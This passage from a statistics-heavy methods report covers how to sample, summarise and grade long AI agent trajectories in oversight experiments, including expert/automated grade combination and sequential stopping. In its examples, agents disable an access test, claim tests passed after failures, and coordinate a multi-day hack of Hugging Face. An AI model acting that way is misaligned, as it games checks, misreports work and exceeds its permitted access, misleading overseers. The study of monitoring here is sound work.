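These rates are too low to judge a single episode reliably. Suppose half of the episodes contain a one-step fault, and judges accept any episode in which they notice no fault. They would accept every good episode but reject only 12% of the bad ones, for an accuracy of 56%. Finding no fault in the sample would lower the probability that an episode is bad only from 50% to 47%.

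In 2 hours, an engineer can spend 3 minutes on each of 40 sampled steps instead of 36 seconds on each of 200. For the four-step fault, sampling is better if the extra time makes the engineer at least 1.7 times as likely to recognise it. For the one-step fault, the extra time would have to make the engineer five times as likely to recognise it, which is impossible if the recognition rate at 36 seconds per step is already above 20%.

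Sampling is more useful for estimating how common a type of fault is across many episodes. At 36 seconds per step, an engineer can read 40 steps from each of five episodes in 2 hours. If all five contain a four-step fault, the samples will include part of it in about three episodes on average, whereas an engineer who reads one full trajectory can find it in only one. Steps from the same episode also resemble one another, and the resulting design effect is another reason to spread the reading across episodes.

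The 59% chance also depends on the judge reading 40 separate steps. If the judge instead reads four blocks of ten consecutive steps, and the four faulty steps directly follow one another, the chance of including any of them falls to about 25%, because a block usually contains either all of them or none. Blocks are easier to understand, though, since each step comes with its neighbours.

### Reading suspicious steps more often

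A team can improve on purely random sampling if it knows which steps are more likely to contain faults. In stratified sampling, it divides the steps into groups, called strata, and samples from each. Suppose that 150 of the 200 steps read or search files, 30 edit the program, and 20 edit or run tests. An engineer worried about disabled tests might read 10, 15 and 15 steps from these groups, respectively. The edit that disabled the access test would then have a 75% chance of being in the sample, compared with 20% under purely random sampling, but a fault in a step that reads or searches files would have only a 7% chance.

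The team could also have an AI model or a simple rule flag suspicious steps and then sample those more heavily. This finds more faults, but the share of faulty steps in the sample no longer reflects the share in the whole trajectory. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If a step had probability π of being in the sample, any fault found there counts as 1/π faults:

estimated number of faulty steps = sum of 1/π over all faulty steps found.

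For example, a scanner flags 20 of the 200 steps. The judge reads 16 of the flagged steps and 24 of the other 180.

| | Steps | Steps read | Probability of being read | Faulty steps found | Weight of each | Estimated faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 24 | 0.133 | 2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | | 10 | | 25 |

Without weighting, the 10 faulty steps among the 40 sampled would give an estimate that 25% of the trajectory is faulty. The weighted estimate is 25 faulty steps out of 200, or 12.5%. It is unbiased because each faulty step has probability π of entering the sample and counts 1/π times if it does, so it adds one to the estimated count on average.

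Weighted estimates can be imprecise. If the judge had found three faulty steps among the unflagged ones instead of two, the estimate would have risen from 25 to 32.5. The standard error is about 10 steps, roughly the same as for a simple random sample of 40. Flagging still helped by giving the judge ten faults to examine instead of about five. It would also have made the estimate more precise if the scanner had flagged nearly all of the faulty steps.

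The method fails if some steps have no chance of being read. If the judge had read only flagged steps, no weighting could account for the 15 faults estimated to be in the unflagged steps. Weighting also doesn't correct for faults the judge missed in the steps that were read. If the judge recognises 60% of faults and raises no false alarms, the true total is about 42 rather than the 25 estimated here.

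### How evaluation bodies choose what to read

Evaluation bodies face the same choice with whole transcripts. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to search every transcript by hand, so it used AI reviewers to help. CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, a person who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating.

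The most detailed published advice is in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR. It recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. It also suggests looking for runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. It advises oversampling rare but important categories. A team that oversamples has to weight the results before reporting how often something happens.

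Their example shows why people should also read transcripts that a scanner did not flag. AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and the researchers suspected that some had refused to take part. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals, but manual review found others that were worded differently. The researchers then built an AI-based scanner, and they recommend checking such scanners against human labels that include unflagged cases. A small check gives limited reassurance. If an expert reads 30 unflagged transcripts and finds no refusals, the 95% interval for the refusal rate among unflagged transcripts still extends to 12%.

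These reviews can change what a score means. In AISI's study, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Someone who looked only at final results might have concluded that the agents lacked the skill.

Serious incidents get much closer attention. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI to understand how its agents had coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few oversight experiments could spend that much expert time on even one episode.

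### Segments that need context

Many steps can be judged only with information from elsewhere. An engineer who sees the agent edit the access test can't tell whether this was a fault without knowing the user's rule about invoices and whether the old test was out of date. A failed command can also be a reasonable experiment. If a fault shows up only when the judge compares two particular steps, such as a failed test and a later claim that all tests passed, a random sample of 40 steps includes both only 4% of the time.

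Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest. Each moment then requires reading about eleven steps, so a judge who can read 40 steps can examine three or four moments. A judge who reads only nearby steps will also miss a relevant instruction that came 150 steps earlier.

When automated graders disagree about an episode in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, a human reviewer gets the disputed segment with the user's objective, the relevant policy, and the state of the system before and after. This is much shorter than the whole trajectory, but someone has to know which policy and which parts of the system are relevant. The reviewer also sees the verdicts and confidence of two AI judges, which an oversight experiment would have to leave out of its unaided condition.

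Omissions are the hardest case because no step contains them. *ROSS* (2026), which describes a method for training AI models on their own past work, has AI reviewers check long histories in small groups of steps with the full history available. It records missing actions separately from wrong ones because a missing action has no text to point to. In one of the runs in *From Review to Reuse*, the agent read the reviews already in a spreadsheet but never used them to filter out old ones before it added more. Each step looks sensible by itself. To catch such a fault, a judge can go through the list of requirements and look for the step that satisfies each one.

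### AI summaries and pointers to evidence

A fourth option is to have an AI model read the trajectory and give the judge a summary or a list of steps to check. Many oversight experiments test this kind of assistance. The summary or list could save most of the reading time, but the judge may miss whatever the AI model missed.

Suppose that the AI model points to a share *s* of the faults. Judges recognise a fault with probability *d*₁ if the AI model pointed to it and *d*₀ if it did not. The share of faults they catch is

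s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₀.

Judges who have a list of pointers may read little else, so they might catch 90% of the faults that the pointers cover (*d*₁) but only 10% of the others (*d*₀). If unaided judges catch 50% of all faults, the pointers would then help only if they cover more than half of the faults.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to *s*. One part of its benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions, each of which stops just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one example, the agent's clean-up would have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep. Eight AI models had to identify the decision and point to the evidence for it. When given the raw trajectory, they found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. When a program first grouped related actions and linked each to its source,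 all eight models improved, and the range rose to 37% to 61%.

For the three models analysed by input size, the average success rate on raw trajectories was 67% for the shortest third of sessions and 42% for the longest third. Grouping the actions raised the rate for the longest sessions to 53%. With the detection rates assumed above, judges would catch 64% of faults if the success rate were 67%, 52% if it were 53%, and 44% if it were 42%. The same kind of assistance could therefore help on short episodes and do harm on long ones.

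These success rates are only a rough guide to *s*. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and unnoticed faults are probably harder to find. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which their method led a coding agent to disclose a problem it had not disclosed otherwise, such as validation data, meant only for checking a model, that had leaked into its training. They did not measure whether the method helped people judge agents' work more accurately.

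Even a pointer to the right step can come with a wrong interpretation. Pilditch and colleagues had an AI model label what the main agent was doing in each of its 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. They note that this makes the labels repeatable but not necessarily correct. The model labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the model may have missed them because it had to choose one main activity for each output.

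Links to the original steps let a judge check such labels. Estes and colleagues propose summaries in which every item cites its step, a program confirms that the quoted text appears there, and the agent's own explanations are marked as such. The program can catch an invented quotation but may miss a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one, and citations can't show what the summary left out. Estes and colleagues plan to give reviewers the code change alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted evidence, and their main outcome will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. That is the right choice because a summary can give reviewers false confidence, as seems to have happened with the new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. It showed a green check mark when the agent had stated that it met a requirement, even if it had not.

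If every assisted judge of an episode reads the same summary, a mistake in it can mislead them all, and adding judges will not average the error out. Generating a new summary for each judge helps if the mistakes vary between summaries. Researchers can also record whether each summary identified the fault and report accuracy separately for episodes where it did and where it didn't. This gives estimates of *d*₁ and *d*₀ and shows how much a wrong summary lowers accuracy.

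*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML keynote on turning long trajectories into evidence for experts, lists as an open question where helping reviewers ends and judging for them begins. This boundary matters most when experts set the reference verdicts. If they read the same summaries as the assisted judges, both groups will tend to miss the same faults, and the assistance will look more accurate than it is. The experts can still use AI tools to search the trajectory, but they should not see the summaries under test and should also read some steps that no tool has flagged.

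## Combining a few expert grades with many automated ones

An AI model can grade a long episode in minutes, so using its grades as reference verdicts would save teams many expert hours. But automated grades can be badly wrong, as METR found when it compared automated tests with maintainers' reviews. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an AI grader that marked answers as right or wrong after reading a few worked examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy for the same answers rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. It did not fall when the examples were equally skewed towards rejections, so such errors won't cancel out across graders.

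A two-stage design uses automated grades without assuming they are accurate. An automated grader scores every episode, and experts grade a random subset. The team uses that subset to measure the grader's average error, then subtracts it from the average automated grade. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general method, usually called PPI, in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Below, expert grades serve as the reference verdicts.

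### Ten expert grades and 990 automated ones

Suppose a company wants to know what share of an agent's 1,000 code changes are acceptable. An automated grader scores all of them, and experts grade ten chosen at random, with these results:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | 5 | 2 |
| **Grader rejects** | 0 | 3 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the automated grades of the other 990 changes. Say the grader accepts 60% of them.
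2. Measure the grader's error on the ten. It accepted 70% and the experts 50%, so it was 20 points too generous.
3. Subtract the error, which gives 40%.

If *f* is the automated grade and *y* the expert grade (1 for acceptable, 0 for not), *N* the number of changes with only an automated grade and *n* the number with both, the estimate is

(average of *f* over the *N*) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n*).

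It is unbiased however poor the grader is, because experts graded a random subset and the grader's average error there is, in expectation, its average error everywhere. The variance is

Var(*f*)/N + Var(*y* − *f*)/n.

Here *y* − *f* is −1 for two changes and 0 for the other eight, which gives a standard error of 13 points and a 95% interval from 14% to 66%. The ten expert grades alone would give 50%, with an interval from 17% to 83%. Almost all of the uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from the second term, so another million automated grades would hardly narrow its interval.

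The original estimator can also do harm. If a grader agrees with experts only 66% of the time, and both accept half of the work, Var(*y* − *f*) is 0.34, while Var(*y*) is 0.25. The team would then do better to ignore the automated grades. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the automated grades by a weight λ, which it estimates from the data and which is close to zero for a useless grader. With the best possible weight, the variance is

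[Var(*y*)/n] × [1 − r² × N/(n + N)],

where *r* is the correlation between automated and expert grades.

### What the correlation is worth

When automated grades far outnumber expert ones, N/(n + N) is close to 1, and each expert grade provides about as much information as 1/(1 − r²) expert grades used alone. If experts and the grader each accept half of the work, *r* is 2a − 1, where a is their rate of agreement.

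| Agreement, if balanced | Correlation | Ten expert grades are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 15.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 27.8 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 52.6 |

The first row uses GDPval's figure for agreement between experts and its automated grader. That figure counts ties as half, so treating it as balanced yes-or-no agreement is an assumption. If the assumption is roughly right, the automated grades increase the value of the expert grades by only about 11%.

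Part of the problem is that GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which on the same assumption is a correlation of 0.42. Even a grader that perfectly predicted the share of experts who would accept each deliverable would have a correlation of only √0.42, or 0.65, with a single expert's grades. Combined with that grader's output, each expert grade would be as informative as 1.7 expert grades used alone. Disagreement among experts therefore limits how many expert grades a better automated grader can save.

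Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculated how many expert labels or measurements predictions could save in three medical datasets. To detect a difference in the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, a study would need 785 expert labels without predictions and 306 with a model whose r² was 0.98. The saving was 61% rather than 98% because only 500 cells had a prediction but no expert label. In their simulations, the gain levelled off at about 10 to 20 predictions per expert label. For average blood pressure, with an r² of 0.26, the number of measurements needed fell from 187 to 142. For the share of skin images that show melanoma, the number of labels needed fell only from 1,334 to 1,296, even though the model ranked images fairly well.

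Melanoma is the most worrying comparison for oversight because only 1.8% of the images showed it, and an agent might disable a safeguard about as rarely. If 2% of episodes are bad, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others is right 95% of the time, but most of its flags are false alarms. Its r² is only 0.23, so each expert grade is worth 1.3 instead of the 5.3 in the table.

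Another limit applies to the strongest agents. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, r² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at most double the value of the expert grades. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain was less than twofold in almost every case, and often far less. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models in those tests are now old, but the limit is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on which models were tested. It doesn't apply when checking work is much easier than doing it, because a grader can then be right more often than the agent. That may be true for code with good tests, but is less likely for open-ended research.

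### Comparing judges with and without assistance

So far, the team has been measuring the agent, but an oversight experiment compares judges' accuracy between conditions. Chen and colleagues show that in a paired design, the relevant correlation is between each episode's difference between conditions when scored with automated grades and the same difference when scored with expert grades. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive the same result for comparing translation systems. They propose choosing among automated graders by the square of this correlation, since it is roughly the share of expert grades that a grader saves.

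For right-or-wrong verdicts, this correlation is easy to calculate, because only the episodes on which the assisted and unaided judges disagree affect the comparison. On those episodes, a wrong automated grade reverses the difference between the two judges' scores. If the automated grade is right about 90% of the time and the two conditions are about equally accurate, the correlation on those episodes is about 0.8.

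Even such a good grader helps little in the 400-hour example, because automated grades can replace some of the reference verdicts but not the judges. When the 400 hours also had to cover 8-hour reference verdicts, the paired study had 33 episodes and could detect a difference of 24 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the best plan is to judge 48 episodes and have experts grade 26 of them, which lowers the detectable difference to 23 points. If the team gets reference verdicts only where the two judges disagree, and they disagree on a fifth of episodes, it does better to have experts grade all of those episodes and ignore the grader.

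The automated grader helps more if the judgments already exist. Suppose engineers have judged 500 code changes both with and without the assistant, and their verdicts differ on 125. In 400 hours, experts can grade 50 of those 125, which is enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Adding automated grades for the other 75 lowers the detectable difference to about 8 points.

### Sending experts the episodes the grader is unsure about

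The probability of expert grading can vary between episodes. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use the model's uncertainty to decide which cases get an expert label. Dividing each correction by the probability that its case was chosen keeps the estimate unbiased, as with the flagged steps in the previous section. The variance is smallest when that probability is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error (the square root of its expected squared error). Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80% compared with classical methods that use no predictions, but their data came from opinion surveys, a census and proteins, not from AI evaluations.

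Suppose an automated grader is confident about 800 of 1,000 episodes and unsure about 200, and the team can afford about 100 expert grades. If the grader is wrong on 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, experts should grade about 59 of the 800 and 41 of the 200. Those 100 grades are as useful as 129 grades of randomly chosen episodes. But if the grader is wrong on 15% of the episodes it is confident about and 5% of the others, the same split is worse than picking at random. The table also shows a compromise that Zrnic and Candès recommend, in which each episode's probability of getting an expert grade is a mixture of the two rules.

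| How the team chooses 100 episodes | Worth in random grades if confidence is accurate | Worth if confidence is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 100 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 122 | 90 |
| By the grader's uncertainty | 129 | 77 |

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in real data. They used a model trained on few examples to predict answers to a US post-election survey, and its uncertainty estimates were poor as a result. Choosing people by that uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing at random. Their remedy estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves towards random selection when they are bad. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the selection rule itself from the data. The mixture is probably the safest choice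 for a small oversight study, which would have little data for either remedy to learn from.

### Splitting a budget between automated and expert grades

The methods above take the number of episodes as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also work out how many to collect. If an automated grade costs *c*_g and an expert grade *c*_h, and *M* is the grader's mean squared error (for yes-or-no grades, its error rate), the best share of episodes for experts to grade at random is

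√[(*c*_g/*c*_h) × M/(Var(*y*) − M)].

If *M* is too close to Var(*y*), experts should grade everything.

If an automated grade costs $2, an expert grade costs $200, and the automated grader is right 90% of the time on balanced work, experts should grade about 8% of episodes. The study then costs half as much as one with expert grades alone. This holds only if the agent's runs already exist. If each new episode also needs a $50 run, an automated grade costs $52 in total, the best share for experts rises to 42%, and the saving compared with expert grades for every episode falls to about 16%. At that run cost, experts should grade every episode if the automated grader is right 80% of the time.

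Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues measured larger savings when they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's in data from Chatbot Arena, a site that compares chatbots. For a typical error of 5 points, their method needed about 40% of the usual budget. However, the conditions were favourable. The "expensive" rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than a person, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Cheap grades were unlimited, and the team could set the policy using comparisons of other models. Without related data, they started with 200 expensive grades to estimate the settings, and the improvement was smaller. In the 400-hour example, 200 grades at 2 hours each would use up the budget.

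*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that expensive labels on 5% of the data were enough to rank systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The expensive grader was again an AI model, GPT-5. By the paper's formula, labelling about 17% would have given more precise estimates for the same money. A ranking can be right even when the measured differences are imprecise, so 5% would often be too little for an oversight study that has to estimate a difference.

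### Assuming the automated verdict

A simpler way to save expert time is to accept the automated verdict for some episodes without checking it. Statisticians call this imputation. For example, a team might send experts only the code changes that pass the automated tests and count the rest as failures.

Suppose 60 of 100 changes pass the tests, and experts review only those 60 and accept 30. The team reports that 30% of the changes are acceptable. But tests can reject good work, for instance because it doesn't use a particular function name. If experts would have accepted 4 of the 40 failed changes, the true figure is 34%. Adding more episodes would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value without revealing the error.

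Imputation can also distort a comparison between conditions. An assisted judge who realises that a test is too strict and accepts a good change would be marked wrong, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

Experts can check the assumption by grading a random sample of the failed changes, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they grade 10 of the 40 and accept none, as many as 10 of the 40 could still be acceptable at the 95% level, which would make the true figure 40% instead of 30%. The team should then turn the imputation into a two-stage design by including the sample and its uncertainty in the estimate, rather than assuming that the ungraded changes are all unacceptable.

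### When the grader and the assistant make the same mistakes

The automated grader and the AI assistance under test may be the same model, or models trained on similar data. If neither notices that the agent disabled the access test, the assisted judge accepts the invoice export and the grader marks that verdict as correct. The grader also marks an unaided judge wrong for finding the fault. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists a preference for their own outputs among the biases of AI judges, so graders may also favour an agent built on the same model.

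This can reverse a result. Suppose the verdicts with and without the assistant differ on 20 of 100 episodes, and the assisted judge is right in 8 of them and the unaided judge in the other 12. The assistant therefore lowers accuracy by 4 points. Suppose also that the grader makes the same mistake as the assisted judge in 9 of those 12 episodes and gets the other 11 disputed episodes right. It then agrees with the assisted judge in 17 of the 20, and the assistant appears to raise accuracy by 14 points.

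Random expert grading corrects this. On average, the expert grades show that the automated difference is 18 points too high, and subtracting that error gives the true loss of 4 points. The shared mistakes reduce precision, because the correlation on the disputed episodes is only 0.34, so each expert grade is worth just 1.13 expert grades used alone. But they don't bias the average as long as the experts don't make the same mistakes. Experts shouldn't see the automated grade, for the same reason that they shouldn't see the assistant's analysis. A study that drops the experts because the grader did well on an earlier dataset loses this correction, and the earlier agreement may not hold for episodes on which the assistant misleads people.

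Choosing episodes by the grader's uncertainty makes shared mistakes harder to find, because the grader is often confident when it makes them. In the example with 800 confident episodes, suppose 20 contain a fault that the grader always misses. The chance that experts see none of the 20 is about 12% if they grade a random tenth of all episodes, but 22% if the team chooses episodes entirely by uncertainty.

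Adding more AI graders helps little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. By the design-effect formula, 32 graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Small expert subsets

The gain of 1/(1 − r²) assumes that the team knows how much weight to give the automated grades. PPI++ has to estimate the weight from the expert grades, and with ten of them the estimate is poor. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost exactly. For normally distributed data with unlimited automated grades, PPI++ beats the expert grades alone only if the correlation exceeds

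1/√(n − 2),

which is 0.35 for ten expert grades. At GDPval's assumed 0.32, the automated grades would make the estimate slightly worse. At a correlation of 0.6, ten expert grades would be worth 12.6 instead of 15.6. Yes-or-no grades aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The intervals can also be too narrow. Mani and colleagues show that the usual formula for PPI++ always gives a smaller estimated variance than the expert grades alone, even when the true variance is larger. In one test on protein data, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 expert labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting reduces this problem. The team splits the expert grades in half, uses each half to set the weight for the other, and averages the two results. However, this raises the minimum correlation, to 0.58 with ten grades.

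Teams create a similar problem if they use the same expert grades to improve the automated grader and then to correct for its errors, because the grader looks more accurate on those episodes than it is on the rest. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which 95% intervals built this way from 200 labels contained the true value 87% of the time, compared with 94% when different labels were used for each step. A team that rewrites its grader's prompt until the grader matches ten experts should get new expert grades for the correction.

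With yes-or-no grades, a small expert-graded subset may also contain none of the automated grader's errors. A grader that is right 90% of the time will agree with all ten expert grades in 35% of studies. The measured error and its estimated variance are then both zero. In the example with 1,000 code changes, the interval would run from 57% to 63%, although a grader with no errors in ten episodes could still be wrong in up to 31% of the others. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their averages, and it can't detect errors that are absent from the sample. Fifty expert grades would miss all of this grader's errors in only about one in 200 studies, but they would take 100 hours at 2 hours each.

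## Stopping a study early

In the paired version of the 400-hour example, each of the 100 episodes takes 4 hours of judging. If the assistant helps a lot, the team may have enough evidence after 50 episodes and could spend the other 200 hours on something else. But if the team tests the results after each batch of episodes and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, it will get false positives far more than 5% of the time.

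Suppose the assistant makes no difference and the team tests the data five times, at equal intervals. The false positive rate rises to 14%, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false positive more often, 23% of the time, because they wouldn't share data as the repeated tests do. With 100 repeated tests, the rate is 37%. A team makes the same mistake if it plans a single test, gets a p-value of 0.08, then pays for 20 more episodes and tests again.

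### Group sequential designs

A group sequential design lets researchers look at the results a few planned times during a study, with a stricter significance threshold at each look to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Medical researchers often use these designs because a trial that runs too long may give patients the worse treatment. The plan for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial, for example, included five looks.

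Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and ends close to the usual 1.96 standard errors. The table applies both to the paired example with three looks, assuming the assisted and unaided verdicts differ on a quarter of episodes. Only those episodes count, as in McNemar's test. A win is an episode on which only the assisted verdict is right, and a loss is one on which only the unaided verdict is right. The test statistic is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the square root of their total.

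| Look | Differing verdicts so far | Pocock threshold | Wins needed | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 33 episodes | 8 | 2.289 (p < 0.022) | 8 | 3.471 (p < 0.0005) | stopping impossible |
| After 67 episodes | 17 | 2.289 (p < 0.022) | 14 | 2.454 (p < 0.014) | 14 |
| After 100 episodes | 25 | 2.289 (p < 0.022) | 19 | 2.004 (p < 0.045) | 18 |

A team that looked only once, after 100 episodes, would also need 18 wins out of 25, so the earlier O'Brien-Fleming looks make a significant result hardly any harder to reach here. If assistance wins 75% of the differing verdicts, about 35% of studies can stop after 67 episodes, which saves 132 hours of judging. Pocock's thresholds also allow one study in ten to stop after 33 episodes, but they make the last look harder to pass. The earlier paired result of 15 wins and 5 losses has a test statistic of 2.24, which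 would be significant at the final look with O'Brien and Fleming's threshold but not with Pocock's.

A team has to raise the maximum sample size to keep the same power under the stricter thresholds. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, gives figures for three looks and 90% power. Pocock's design has a maximum sample size 15% larger than a fixed study's, but its average is 28% smaller if the effect is as large as planned. O'Brien and Fleming's design has a maximum only 2% larger, and its average is 20% smaller for the same effect. If there is no effect, both designs use slightly more data than a fixed study. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds are usually the better choice for a team that has 400 hours and can't get more.

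Experts rarely finish exactly a third of their judgments on the planned day. Alpha spending handles this by setting how much of the 5% false positive risk the team may use by the time it has any given share of the data. If the first look comes late, the team recalculates the thresholds. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, researchers had 38% of their data at the first look instead of a third, so that look's threshold rose from p = 0.0226 to p = 0.0253 and the second look's fell slightly. However, the team must not choose when to look based on the results so far.

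A team can also stop for futility, when a significant result has become unlikely. Suppose that after 60 episodes the assistant has 8 wins and 7 losses, and the team expects 10 more differing verdicts from the other 40 episodes. A significant result requires 18 wins out of 25, so the assistant would have to win all ten. Even if its true win rate is 75%, the chance of that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Stopping would save 160 hours. A futility rule slightly lowers power, because some of the stopped studies would have reached significance. *Sequential Analysis* recommends making the rule non-binding, so that the team can ignore it and continue without raising the false positive rate.

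### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), lets researchers analyse the accumulated results after every episode. Wald developed it during the Second World War, and the US government restricted the work because the test greatly reduced the number of observations needed.

The test compares two specific hypotheses. In the paired example, one is that assistance wins 50% of the differing verdicts, and the other is that it wins 75%. If a quarter of episodes get differing verdicts, the second hypothesis means that assistance raises accuracy by 12.5 points. The team keeps track of how much more probable the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first:

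1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each win, multiply the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. After each loss, multiply it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Ignore episodes on which both verdicts are right or both are wrong.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stop and conclude that assistance helps. If it falls to β/(1 − α), stop and conclude that it doesn't help as much as hoped. Otherwise, judge another episode.

Here α is the accepted false positive rate and β is 1 minus the power. With α at 5% and power at 80%, the thresholds are 0.8/0.05 = 16 and 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. Seven wins in a row bring the ratio to 17 and end the study after about 28 episodes. Three losses in a row also end it, by bringing the ratio to 0.125. With 15 wins and 5 losses the ratio is 13.7, so a team that had not already stopped would need one more win to reach the upper threshold.

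This version is one-sided, because it asks only whether assistance helps. A fixed one-sided test has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, so it needs

[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.25]² ≈ 22.5

differing verdicts. That rounds up to 23, or about 90 episodes and 360 hours.

The average for Wald's test comes from the logarithm of the ratio. If assistance wins 75% of the time, each differing verdict adds an average of

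0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.131.

The study ends at the upper threshold 80% of the time and at the lower one 20% of the time, so the logarithm ends at an average of

0.8 × ln 16 + 0.2 × ln 0.21 = 1.91.

Dividing 1.91 by 0.131 gives about 15 differing verdicts, or 58 episodes and 232 hours.

This formula slightly underestimates the number of episodes needed because it assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, while in practice it usually jumps past. An exact calculation gives an average of 17 differing verdicts, or 68 episodes. The extra episodes also make the test slightly more accurate than planned, with 85% power and a false positive rate of 4.5%.

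The number of episodes varies a great deal from one study to another:

| Differing verdicts | Approximate number of episodes | Share of studies that have stopped by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28 | 20% |
| 10 | 40 | 35% |
| 15 | 60 | 61% |
| 23 | 92 | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 81% |
| 32 | 128 | 91% |

With Wald's test, nearly a quarter of studies need more differing verdicts than the fixed test, and the number needed has no upper limit. With 100 episodes, about one team in five would run out of hours before reaching a decision. If those teams conclude that they have not shown a benefit, the power falls to about 68%. Wald's test is therefore better suited to a team that can occasionally exceed its budget than to one with a hard limit.

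Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that if one of the two hypotheses is exactly true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* points out that the proof doesn't cover values between the two hypotheses. In this example, the test needs an average of about 12 differing verdicts if assistance makes no difference, but about 19 if assistance wins 63% of the time. A variant called the 2-SPRT reduces the average for these in-between values.

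An oversight team can't always check its results after every episode. When verdicts differ, the team needs a reference verdict to count a win or a loss, so a slow expert panel delays the decision on whether to stop. A counterbalanced design is balanced only at the end of each block, so in the earlier plan with four judges and eight episodes, the team should check after every eighth episode. Wald's calculation also assumes that verdicts are independent. With only a few judges, one who benefits unusually much from the assistant can cause the study to end early.

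### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason, including running out of money.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains how to build a confidence sequence from a family of tests. In the paired example, there is one test for each possible win rate θ. Each test takes the average probability of the observed wins and losses over all win rates from 0% to 100% and divides it by their probability if θ is the true rate. If θ is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence sequence consists of all values of θ for which the ratio is still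 below 20.

After 15 wins and 5 losses, the ordinary exact interval for the win rate runs from 51% to 91%, while this confidence sequence runs from 42% to 95% and so still includes 50%. If assistance keeps winning about three quarters of the time, the sequence excludes 50% only after about 37 differing verdicts, which would take nearly 150 episodes.

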